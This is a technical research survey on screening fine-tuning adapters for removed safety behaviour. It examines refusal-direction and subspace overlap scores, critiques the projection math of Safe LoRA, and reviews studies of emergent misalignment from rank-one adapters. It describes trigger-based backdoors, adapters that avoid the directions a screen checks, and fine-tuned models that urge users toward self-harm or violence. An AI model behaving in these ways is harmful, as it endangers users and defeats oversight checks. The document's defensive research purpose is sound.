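Suppose r̂ is a random unit vector in d dimensions. Its squared components add up to 1, so each averages 1/d along any set of perpendicular axes. On average, r̂ therefore captures 1/d of any update's squared norm, whatever the update's rank. For d = 4096, the squared score averages about 0.00024, which corresponds to a score of 1/64, or about 0.016. A random k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of the squared norm on average.

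A 4096 by 4096 matrix flattened into a vector has 16,777,216 entries, so the squared cosine between two random matrices of this size averages 1 in 16,777,216. The cosine itself is typically about 1/4096, or 0.00024, and can be positive or negative. So 0.00024 is the typical size of the cosine for V, but for a residual direction it is the average squared cosine.

| Score | Value expected by chance, d rows and n columns | With d = n = 4096 |
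|---|---|---|
| Squared score for one output direction | 1/d | 0.00024 |
| Cosine with V | about ±1/√(dn) | ±0.00024 |
| Energy kept by k output directions | k/d | 0.024 for k = 100 |
| Share inside k₁ output and k₂ input directions | k₁k₂/(dn) | 0.0006 for 100 of each |
| Mode subspace overlap | max(k₁, k₂)/d | 0.024 for 8 and 100 |

Random scores also vary around these averages. For a rank-one update and a random direction in 4096 dimensions, about one score in twenty exceeds 0.031. An adapter that changes both writing matrices in 32 layers has 64 scores, and if all its output directions were random, the highest would typically be about 0.04. A screener who reports the highest score should therefore compare it with the highest of 64 random scores. The screener can instead pool the matrices by dividing the sum of their squared numerators by the sum of their squared norms, which keeps the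 average at 1/d. Pooling hides a change concentrated in one small update, so it makes sense to record both the highest score and the pooled score.

The baseline for a subspace depends on the rule for choosing k. Ponkshe and colleagues set k as a fraction of the matrix's smaller dimension, so with a fraction of 0.25, a random subspace would keep 25% of the squared norm if the matrix is square. The up matrix in Llama-2-7B has 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, so the same fraction gives k = 1,024 and a baseline of 1,024/11,008, or 9.3%. Under the 95% rule of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, the baseline depends on V. If V's singular values were all equal, the subspace would need 95% of V's directions, and almost any update would score highly.

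A low-rank update also can't reach a cosine of 1 with V if V has a higher rank. For a rank-8 update, the maximum is the norm of V's eight largest singular values divided by the norm of all of them. If V had 4,096 equal singular values, the maximum would be √(8/4096), or about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.02 would be nearly half the maximum and about 80 times the typical chance value. A screener should compute this maximum once per matrix, using V's actual singular values.

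Random directions are a weak control, however, because training doesn't choose directions at random, and even updates from harmless data can overlap with V more than chance would predict. Ponkshe and colleagues use two controls when they project updates. The first replaces V with a random matrix of the same size. The second draws k of V's singular directions at random instead of taking the leading k, which tests whether the leading directions are special. On average, both controls keep k/d of the update's squared norm if V is square and has full rank. In their experiments, the share kept by the leading directions also grew linearly with k, as it would by chance. For screening, a direction unrelated to safety, such as one for writing style, would be a stricter control than either.

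### Whether the adapter adds or removes refusal

The score for r̂ is a length, so it has no sign. The sign of a single component doesn't show whether the update pushes along r̂ or against it, because a rank-one update baᵀ equals (−b)(−a)ᵀ. The direction of b depends on how training, or the software computing the decomposition, happened to split the product.

Whether a rank-one adapter adds or removes refusal depends on the input, so the weights alone do not determine it. For an input x, the update adds b(aᵀx) to the residual stream, and the component of this along the refusal direction r̂ is (r̂ᵀb)(aᵀx). The sign of aᵀx can vary between prompts, so the same adapter can increase the refusal signal on one prompt and reduce it on another.

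A screener can supply the inputs without running the adapter. One runs the unadapted model on a set of prompts, records the vectors that enter each matrix, and stores their average μ. The quantity

r̂ᵀΔWμ

then estimates how much the adapter changes the component along r̂ for such prompts. It equals the average of r̂ᵀΔWx over the recorded inputs exactly, because matrix multiplication is linear. It is only an estimate for the adapted model, whose earlier layers will have changed the inputs to later ones. The recording has to happen only once per base model, and each further adapter costs a few multiplications.

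For the example update and r̂ = (1, 0), the row r̂ᵀΔW is (3, 0). If the average input is (−0.5, 2) on harmful prompts and (0.1, 2) on harmless ones, the estimates are −1.5 and 0.3. This adapter would weaken refusal on harmful prompts and slightly strengthen it on harmless ones. Averaging over both sets together would combine these effects into one number, so the screener should store a separate μ for each set.

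For the attention output matrix, μ must be the average of the heads' concatenated outputs, and for the down matrix, the average of the MLP's inner-layer activations. Both averages should be taken over the same token positions as r̂. Value matrices can again be handled by multiplying head by head by the attention output matrix, with μ weighted by how much each head attends to each token. Query and key updates have no comparable estimate.

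The estimate is easier to interpret when compared with the length of the unscaled r, which is the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along r̂ at the layer where r came from. Summing r̂ᵀΔWμ over the writing matrices in the layers before that point gives a rough shift in the same units. If the gap is 10 and the sum for harmful prompts is −8, the adapter would close most of the gap, ignoring knock-on effects.

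The signed estimate can miss a backdoor because it is an average over the recorded prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger, and positive and negative effects on different prompts can cancel. If the unsigned score is high but the signed estimate is near zero, the update can write along r̂ but doesn't do so on average for the recorded prompts. This pattern is expected from a backdoor, but also from an adapter for a specialised topic that the prompts don't cover.

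The base model's weights partly indicate, without any prompts, whether an adapter cancels or strengthens the original matrix's output along r̂. The row r̂ᵀW describes this output, and its cosine with r̂ᵀΔW is negative if the adapter tends to cancel it. The cosine is −1 for the edit by Arditi and colleagues, ΔW = −r̂(r̂ᵀW), and +1 for the same edit with the opposite sign, which would double the output along r̂. Both have an unsigned score of 1. The cosine treats every possible input as equally relevant, so the estimate with μ is preferable when activations are available.

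The sign of the cosine with V is unambiguous, because changing the signs of b and a together doesn't change bᵀVa. Unlike a projection, the cosine would therefore reveal an adapter that reverses V's leading directions, but a negative cosine alone doesn't show that the adapter weakens refusal.

### The two matrices in Safe LoRA

Hsu and colleagues compare each update with its projection using a cosine, and they define two matrices for the projection. The algebra below follows directly from their definitions but does not appear in their paper.

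The first matrix is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

If V is square and invertible, (VᵀV)⁻¹ equals V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹. The product becomes VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is the identity matrix, so every update has a cosine of exactly 1 with its projection. If V is square but not invertible, VᵀV has no inverse either, so the formula as written is undefined. The query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B, which Hsu and colleagues adapted, are square.

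The second matrix, which they introduce as a faster approximation, is

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

Generating C took 0.0086 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 2.1714 seconds for Ĉ. The formula for the similarity test contains Ĉ, but the method overview and the plot of layer scores use C.

If V has singular values σᵢ and output directions uᵢ, C multiplies the part of an update along uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖_F. The factor σᵢ² reweights the directions, and dividing by ‖V‖_F rescales the whole update. C is therefore not a projector, because applying it a second time changes the result, whereas a projector leaves any vector already in the subspace unchanged.

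A small example shows how this affects the score. Let V be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. Its norm is √10, so C is diagonal with entries 2.85 and 0.32, while Ĉ is the identity. Applying C makes an update that writes only along the first axis 2.85 times as large and shrinks one that writes only along the second to about a third of its size. In both cases, the cosine between the update and the result is 1. An update that writes equally along both axes has a cosine of 10/(√2 × √82), or 0.78. The lowest possible cosine is 0.6, for an update with 90% of its squared norm along the weaker axis. Moving the remaining 10% to that axis would raise the score to 1.

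In general, if pᵢ is the share of the update's squared norm along uᵢ, the cosine is

Σpᵢσᵢ² / √(Σpᵢσᵢ⁴)

The score is 1 whenever the whole update lies along directions in which V has the same non-zero strength, even if that strength is very low. It therefore measures how unevenly C stretches the update rather than how much of the update lies along V's main directions. A random update scores 1 if V's singular values are all equal and about 1/√d if one of them dominates, so the same score can mean different things for different matrices.

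The cosine also doesn't measure the change in size, because it divides out both norms. Suppose V is 4096 by 4096 and has a norm of 4. If its singular values are all equal, C shrinks every update about a thousandfold, but the cosine is still 1. If V has only one non-zero singular value, C multiplies the part of the update along the corresponding singular direction by four and removes the rest.

Hsu and colleagues compared the two matrices on adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples, the unprojected adapter had a harmfulness score of 4.66 on their scale from 1 to 5. The score fell to 1.055 with C and 1.18 with Ĉ. On MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality scored out of 10, the unprojected adapter got 4.54, compared with 6.34 for C and 5.96 for Ĉ. If Ĉ had been the identity, it would have left both scores unchanged. Hsu and colleagues don't discuss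 this discrepancy. Some of the V matrices may have been close enough to singular for the computed inverse to be inaccurate, or the code may have differed from the formula.

The result for C is easier to explain, because shrinking the update a lot could be enough to restore refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested a projection in the style of Safe LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against adapters from attackers who had adapted to defences. In one of these tests, the projection left 8% of the update's norm. A control that shrank each matrix's update to the same norm without changing its direction restored refusal equally well, to between 94% and 98%. Shrinkage doesn't explain the result for Ĉ, because an exact projection onto the whole space would not shrink the update.

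A screener can avoid these difficulties by keeping only V's k leading output directions as the columns of U and projecting with UUᵀ. Because UUᵀ is a true projector, the cosine between an update and its projection is the square root of the energy-kept ratio, with a known baseline of about √(k/d). The screener can decompose V once per matrix and reuse the result for all later adapters.

### Scores based on distance

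Some scores use the distance between an update and its projection instead of the angle. In an appendix, Hsu and colleagues sum 1/(1 + ‖CΔW − ΔW‖) over the layers, so a higher total means greater similarity. This score depends on the size of the update as well as its direction. If C shrinks an update almost to nothing, the distance is close to ‖ΔW‖, and the score mostly measures how large the adapter is.

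Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that cosine similarity discriminates poorly in high dimensions. Their defence, *Safe Pruning LoRA*, deletes suspicious layers of an adapter. For each layer, it takes the distance between ΔW and its projection, subtracts the average distance over all layers, and scales the result using the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Subtracting the average is suitable for ranking layers within one adapter, which is their aim, but not for comparing adapters, because the scores within each adapter average zero however far its layers are from their projections.

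Ao and colleagues' projection has the same formula as Ĉ, although they describe it as using the pseudo-inverse, which exists for every matrix. This handles a singular V, but the projection is still the identity when V is square and invertible. All the distances would then be zero, and so would the interquartile range, leaving the score undefined. They adapted the four attention matrices of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which are all square, yet they report usable scores. Either those V matrices lacked full rank or the computation departed from the formula, so anyone adopting a published implementation should first check how far its projection matrix is from the identity.

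## Does overlap tell harmful updates from harmless ones

An overlap score can screen adapters only if harmful ones tend to score differently from harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this for subspaces built from the alignment difference V and found almost no difference between harmful and harmless updates. They used only full fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to adapters. Even so, it removes the main reason to expect a raw energy-kept ratio to reveal harm.

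### The models and their updates

The study covers the base and chat versions of Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. The reference subspace is the span of V's leading output directions. For the two Llama models, Ponkshe and colleagues also report results with the safety-only difference.

They then fine-tuned each model on data they knew to be useful, harmful or a mixture of the two. The useful update came from 20,000 maths word problems in the MetaMathQA dataset, and the harmful update from 4,000 unsafe question-and-answer pairs in BeaverTails. The mixture, with 20% harmful data, represented a contaminated dataset. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini grade the answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

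Each test added only one part of an update back to the model, either the part inside the subspace or the part outside it. The tests used subspaces of increasing size, with random directions of V and a random matrix as controls.

### Equal overlap, unequal effects

The energy-kept ratio grew linearly at the same rate for the maths update and the harmful update, and for V's leading directions and both controls. A screener who ranked these updates by this ratio would have learned almost nothing about which were harmful.

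The directions did differ in how much they affected behaviour. The table shows what happened when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a number of directions equal to a quarter of each matrix's smaller dimension. "Random" is the random-matrix control.

| Model | Maths accuracy, before → full update | Leading part only | Random part only | Harmfulness, before → full update | Leading part only | Random part only |
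|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In the smallest Qwen model, the leading part preserved 43% of the gain in maths and 46% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21% and 19% for the random part. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that V's leading directions are those along which a weight change affects behaviour most, whatever the model learns from it.

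In all five models, keeping the part of a harmful update inside V's subspace left the model more harmful than keeping a random part with about the same squared norm. This contradicts the assumption behind Safe LoRA, which treats the part inside the subspace as the safe part.

The table gives weaker support to the claim that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally. In three of the models, their advantage over random directions in maths is one percentage point or less, which is about the size of the sampling error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The differences in harmfulness are clearer. In Llama-2 7B, for example, the leading part preserved 36% of the increase and the random part 10%. V's leading directions may therefore matter more for harmful behaviour than for maths in some models. The energy-kept ratio would still not detect this, because it weights every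 unit of squared norm equally, regardless of how much that unit changes the model's behaviour.

### Removing the leading directions

High overlap with V did not identify the harmful part of the mixed update either. Ponkshe and colleagues deleted the part of the update that lay inside V's subspace. If high overlap were a sign of danger, this should have removed the harm and left the maths ability, but accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Deleting V's leading directions was worse than deleting the same number of random directions, because it reduced maths accuracy more while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

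These results appear as curves. The exact figures for the mixed update seem to come from the opposite operation, since harmfulness rises instead of falling as the subspace grows, so readers should not treat them as removal results.

A drop in harmfulness could also mean that the edited model had become incoherent or had started refusing everything, but results on the two smaller Qwen models fit neither explanation. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 61–62% and 64–65%, respectively, across all settings. They refused only 3–4% and 5–6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal.

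### Which updates resemble one another

A safety subspace might still exist outside V's leading directions. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for one by comparing whole updates in pairs, using mode subspace overlap. If some region of the weights were reserved for safety, chat training and harmful training should both change it, though in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap strongly. A maths update should leave that region mostly unchanged.

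Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces would, but V and the harmful update were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. The maths and harmful updates resembled each other more. When the safety-only difference replaced V, the closest pair was the maths and safety updates, and the harmful update was much further from the safety update.

Some of the similarity between the maths and harmful updates may come from the training procedure. Both started from the same chat model and used the same optimiser settings, whereas V comes from a developer's far longer and more varied training. The safety-only comparison is harder to explain this way, because the shared BeaverTails source should have made the safety and harmful updates more similar.

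However, the safety-only training did not make the models very safe. It lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat model. A subspace from such training is a weak candidate for where safety resides, so finding nothing special about it is little evidence about better safety training. The weight tests showed the same pattern when repeated on Llama-3.2 1B after safety training with direct preference optimisation.

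### What the activation test can rule out

In their last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations instead of weights. They ran 5,000 prompts from each of three sets: competition maths problems, harmful BeaverTails questions, and toxic statements from ToxiGen. They recorded the activation vector at the last generated token in every layer of the chat model and of the versions fine-tuned on the maths data and on the mixture, then measured the overlap between the three sets' subspaces. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths problems, and sometimes they overlapped less.

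Two sets of activations can occupy nearly the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart, so this need not conflict with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Suppose every harmful prompt gives the vector (10, 1) and every harmless prompt gives (10, −1). The leading direction of each set is almost horizontal, and their subspace overlap is 0.96, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates the prompts perfectly. Mode subspace overlap mostly reflects the large components that all prompts share, so a small difference hardly affects it, even if that difference separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

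Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a given model. They dispute that safety has a stable subspace, separate from general ability, that a defender could edit or protect in isolation. Their results therefore count against screens based on V's subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues did not test screens that score updates against a refusal direction.

### From full fine-tuning to adapters

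The study used one harmful dataset and one useful dataset per model, which is enough to challenge the idea of a safety subspace but not to estimate how often a given threshold would misclassify an adapter. The harmful training was also fairly mild in the Qwen models, none of which scored above 2.16 on the five-point scale. Stronger attacks might produce different updates. All five models came from two families, and the largest had 7 billion parameters.

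The measures are also limited because they project only the output side and ignore sign. The study did not test the signed cosine with V. It did restrict the projections to one layer at a time, for ten layers of the smallest Qwen model, and found no layer that separated safety from learning. This result doesn't rule out a pattern spread over many matrices, which a classifier trained on labelled adapters might detect. It also doesn't rule out nonlinear structure, as the paper acknowledges.

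The largest gap for a screener is that all these updates came from full fine-tuning. A fully fine-tuned update can spread over thousands of directions, so its overlap with a large subspace tends towards the average. A rank-8 adapter has only eight output directions, so its overlap can be much further from that average. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) compared the two forms of training in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* by teaching reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. They measured the updates' stable rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of an update (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value). For full fine-tuning of a 14B model, it was about 40 to 100 in most layers, yet rank-one adapters made the models about as safe and preserved their reasoning better.

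Rounding may have widened this difference in the experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues. They loaded their models in bfloat16 and used a learning rate of 0.00001, which is roughly how far their optimiser moves each weight in one step. If the weights stayed in that format during training, rounding would erase a step of this size for any weight above about 0.004, so only smaller weights would change. This would tend to scatter an update across many directions regardless of the training data, which could help explain why the overlap looked like chance. Adapter training would largely avoid the problem because it stores A and B separately from the large original weights. Repeating the projection experiment with harmful and harmless adapters would show whether the linear pattern holds.

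### Safety training that looks orthogonal

Other work seems to support the opposite view, that safety occupies its own subspace. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a LoRA adapter reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 18.3% to 0.45%, while MMLU fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning on the same data also stopped nearly all the attacks, but MMLU dropped to 9.3.

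Mou and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. For each matrix, they compared the update with the original weights by taking the eight leading input directions of each, computing the 64 dot products between the two sets, and keeping the largest. In the matrices where this number was highest, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that the adapter builds a nearly orthogonal safety subspace, which would explain why it doesn't affect other abilities.

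This is consistent with the finding that safety and harmful updates share directions with ordinary learning. Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the model's existing weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare updates with one another. Suppose a matrix responds mainly to inputs along (1, 0, 0), while a safety adapter and a harmful adapter both respond to inputs along (0, 1, 0). The safety adapter's input direction is perpendicular to the matrix's leading direction but identical to the harmful adapter's. Low similarity to the original weights therefore doesn't show whether a screener could tell the two adapters apart, and Mou and colleagues included no harmful adapters in their comparison.

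"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for this measurement. If a matrix has full rank and no more columns than rows, its input directions span the entire input space, so no update can be perpendicular to all of them, and the test covers only the leading eight. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 matrices of the kinds that adapters usually change, which gives about 14,000 dot products. If the directions were random, the largest would be around 0.06, so a value just under 0.1 is not far from chance. The adapter seems to overlap little with the matrix's strongest input directions, which is a weaker claim than saying it avoids the model's existing abilities.

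Adapters trained on 4,000 finance or coding examples had higher similarity to the original weights than the safety adapter, and they damaged general performance more. This suggests the measure may help predict side effects. But it would be a poor safety screen, because a coding adapter would look more suspicious than one that teaches refusal, and the experiment doesn't show how high an adapter that removes refusal would score.

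Mou and colleagues also found that the similarity jumped when they extracted more singular directions than the adapter's rank. The extra directions have singular values of practically zero, so the adapter has almost no effect along them. A subspace comparison should therefore use no more directions than the adapter's rank.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove that low-rank training can preserve an existing skill under certain conditions, including that the inputs relevant to the old and new tasks lie in perpendicular subspaces. They assume this condition rather than measure it, so their proof doesn't supply the missing evidence. Their method also failed to balance safety and usefulness well on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model.

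### Few directions, but not separate ones

Several papers report that safety depends on only a few weight directions. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, computed gradients, the directions in weight space that increase a training loss fastest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten singular directions accounted for 85% of the squared norm of the gradient for refusing harmful requests, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that 20 directions are enough to restore safety after harmful fine-tuning.

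Refusals may look simpler partly because they are short and alike. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so a few such refusals can't produce as many directions as long maths solutions. More importantly, a behaviour can depend on a few directions that other skills also use. Ponkshe and colleagues dispute that the directions are specific to safety, and a low rank doesn't show that they are.

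The sign of the cosine between gradients is more informative for screening. Zhang and colleagues found a strongly negative cosine between the safety gradient and the gradient for harmful data, so a training step towards the harmful answers makes refusal less likely. For maths and code, the cosine fluctuated around zero and was negative more often than positive. An unsigned overlap would discard this difference. Harmless training often pushes against safety too, but less strongly, so screening by sign alone would flag many ordinary adapters.

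Their defence recomputes the safety gradient at every training step. When it conflicts with the task gradient, the defence removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient's leading directions. On harmful data, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama from 95.5% to 1.9%, close to the original 1.5%. On maths data, accuracy was 84.7% with the defence and 84.9% without it. A defence that acts during training lets the model learn the task in another way, whereas cutting a finished update only deletes what the model has learned. This may explain why accuracy fell so little here, despite the trade-off that Ponkshe and colleagues found.

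A screener who receives a finished adapter could still use the safety gradient as a reference. The inner product of the adapter's update with this gradient, taken at the chat model's weights, gives a first-order estimate of how much the adapter raises the loss on refusals. Computing it takes no more work than computing the cosine with V. Zhang and colleagues used gradients only to guide training, so it is not yet known whether this score separates harmful finished adapters from harmless ones. The estimate would become less accurate for larger updates.

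*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) also reports a selective effect. Its method records the activations that harmful prompts produce and constrains the adapter not to change how the model processes them. Removing this constraint raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.6% to 52.0%, while task accuracy only changed from 28.0% to 28.6%. For screening, this favours checking an adapter's input side against recorded activations over checking its output side against V.

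Even with a better reference, overlap would not reveal what the training data contained. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves, under conditions on the shape of the loss, that training that starts nearly perpendicular to safety-sensitive directions can still drift into them. Harmless adapters can therefore acquire real overlap. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats safety and general learning as entangled in the ordinary weights and tries to separate them by expressing the weights in a different form. Harmful adapters can also avoid a chosen set of directions. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), Lu, Sha and colleagues restored harmful behaviour in every trial using rank-one adapters with a randomly chosen, frozen input direction.

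## What a single rank-one adapter can do

Lu and colleagues used rank-one adapters to make a model comply with harmful requests. A rank-one adapter can also make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions on subjects absent from the adapter's training data. Rank one is the lowest rank an update can have, so a hub cannot assume that an adapter is safe to accept without scoring just because its rank is low.

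### How researchers score emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to coding requests, each with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. On questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a quick way to make money. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Later studies produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports.

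Most studies still score the effect as Betley and colleagues did. Researchers ask the model eight open questions unrelated to the training subject, sample many answers to each, and have a second language model give every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, which the second model might rate as badly aligned.

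The resulting rates are hard to compare between papers. Nadaf points out that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on their eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The denominator also varies: Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, repeated the insecure-code recipe on a 32B coding model and found that 6.6% of coherent answers, or 4.8% of all answers, were misaligned. The judge in Nadaf's experiments used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a rate with a cutoff at 30 mostly measures how often the judge gave one particular score.

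An adapter can score badly on this test and still refuse harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found no strong signal. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly affects how a model answers harmless questions.

### How one direction can affect every answer

Suppose a rank-one adapter changes one down matrix. With r = 1, the scaling factor α/r is just α, and for each token the adapter adds

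α(aᵀx)b

to the residual stream, where x is the vector entering the matrix. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a has 13,824 entries and b has 5,120, so the whole adapter consists of 18,944 trained numbers in a model of more than 14 billion.

A rank-one adapter can affect every answer if a overlaps with a component that nearly all inputs share. We can write x as m + z, where m is the average input over ordinary text and z is the deviation for a particular token. If aᵀm is 2 and aᵀz stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the adapter adds between 1.5α and 2.5α times b at every token, whatever the topic. It works much like a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If aᵀm is zero, the adapter acts only on inputs with an unusual component along a, as a narrow skill or a hidden trigger would require.

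Training on bad financial advice does little to discourage an adapter that causes general misalignment, because none of the examples cover other subjects. Training may even favour such an adapter. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that general misalignment takes a smaller weight change than misalignment confined to one subject and is also the more stable solution.

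Rank limits the number of directions in an update but not its size along any of them. The scaling factor, α/r, determines how quickly that size can grow. Training starts with b at zero, and the widely used Adam optimiser moves each entry by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a hundred steps in a constant direction would bring each entry of b to 0.002 and its length to about 0.14. A rank-one adapter with α = 256 has a scaling factor of 256, so the vector that it multiplies by aᵀx would have a length of about 37. A rank-32 adapter with α = 64 has a scaling factor of only 2.

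The overlap score with a residual direction depends only on b here, so two adapters with the same b get the same score even if one acts on every token and the other acts only on a trigger. The signed estimate from recorded inputs distinguishes them.

### Misalignment at low and high rank

Turner et al. and Soligo et al. first reported in 2025 that rank-one adapters can cause emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, down to single rank-one adapters. According to Kaczér et al., it appeared consistently in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters with rank-one adapters in only a few layers.

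In a separate check, Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice using one rank-one adapter with α = 256, the setting from the earlier work. They sampled 50 answers to each of the eight questions at regular points in training. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training on the risky data began. A rank-32 adapter on all the usual matrices also made the model misaligned.

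More trainable capacity can even reduce misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of different ranks for Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The rate of insecure code instead rose unevenly, from 1.4% at rank 1 to 5.4% at rank 64. They argue that a low-rank adapter has too little room to learn the narrow coding habit separately, so training amplifies a careless or malicious persona that the model can already represent. Shifting the original chat model's activations towards this persona did lower its loss on insecure code, but it also lowered its loss on secure code by about 70% as much.

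The scaling factor may account for part of the trend. Drake and Eberstadt use the α/√r convention, so if they kept α at their usual 64, the factor would fall from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64. The trend is also specific to one model size and one dataset. The 14B and 7B models stayed at or below about 2% misaligned answers at every rank, and full fine-tuning of the 32B model on bad medical advice produced about 22%. These results rule out treating a low rank as evidence of safety, but they don't support a general rule that low-rank adapters are more dangerous.

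### Disputes about onset and recovery

Researchers disagree about whether the misalignment appears suddenly. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) recounts that in the original rank-one experiments, the model learned the misaligned directions within a narrow window of training steps, and the transition appeared in both the weights and the behaviour.

Rao and colleagues looked for the same signature in their rank-one adapter. At each step, they computed the cosine between two displacements, one from the adapter's current position back to its position five steps earlier and one forward to its position five steps later. A straight path gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. They found a spike around step 200 of the first training phase, but it did not coincide with a change in misalignment. In later phases, the cosine had many peaks whether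 the model was becoming more or less aligned. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds because they compare the spike from the rank-one run with misalignment rates from the rank-32 run, though they report similar patterns in both.

A mismatch in timing would not by itself rule out a transition. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* also describes work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm had peaked. They measured this with order parameters, quantities borrowed from physics that track a system's change from one state to another. But in most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell, which suggests a gradual change rather than a sudden jump.

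Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the coding task. Two adapters trained on the same data for different lengths of time could therefore behave differently, so the dataset's name would be a poor way for a screener to label known adapters. They also found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

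Rao and colleagues also studied recovery by training the model on the risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky training failed to bring it back. But the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky training could misalign the model again, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

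Nadaf objects that the length difference came from the safe answers written for this experiment and was not present in the original misalignment datasets. That seems right. The result undermines claims about quick and lasting repair, but not the evidence that a rank-one adapter can cause misalignment.

### Do separately trained adapters converge?

A shared harmful direction would give screeners an obvious reference to compare adapters against. The earliest evidence for one comes from Soligo and colleagues, who extracted a misalignment direction from the activations of each of several fine-tuned models. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

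Nadaf compared three published adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained respectively on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. With a common component subtracted, the shifts they caused in the residual stream had a sharing index of 0.90, ranging from 0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers. Matched random adapters scored 0.11. These adapters change seven kinds of matrix, so none is a single rank-one update. The index also measures activations, so it doesn't show that the adapters' weights would have similar overlap scores.

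Nadaf also found some transfer in behaviour, measured by the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Training on bad financial advice raised this difference by 51 nats (natural-log units) on medical questions, and training on bad medical advice raised it by 11 nats on financial questions. Nadaf could test only this pair of subjects in both directions.

Random adapters are a limited control. All three datasets consist of advice, so part of the 0.90 could reflect a shared format or tone. Adapters trained on good advice would test this more directly.

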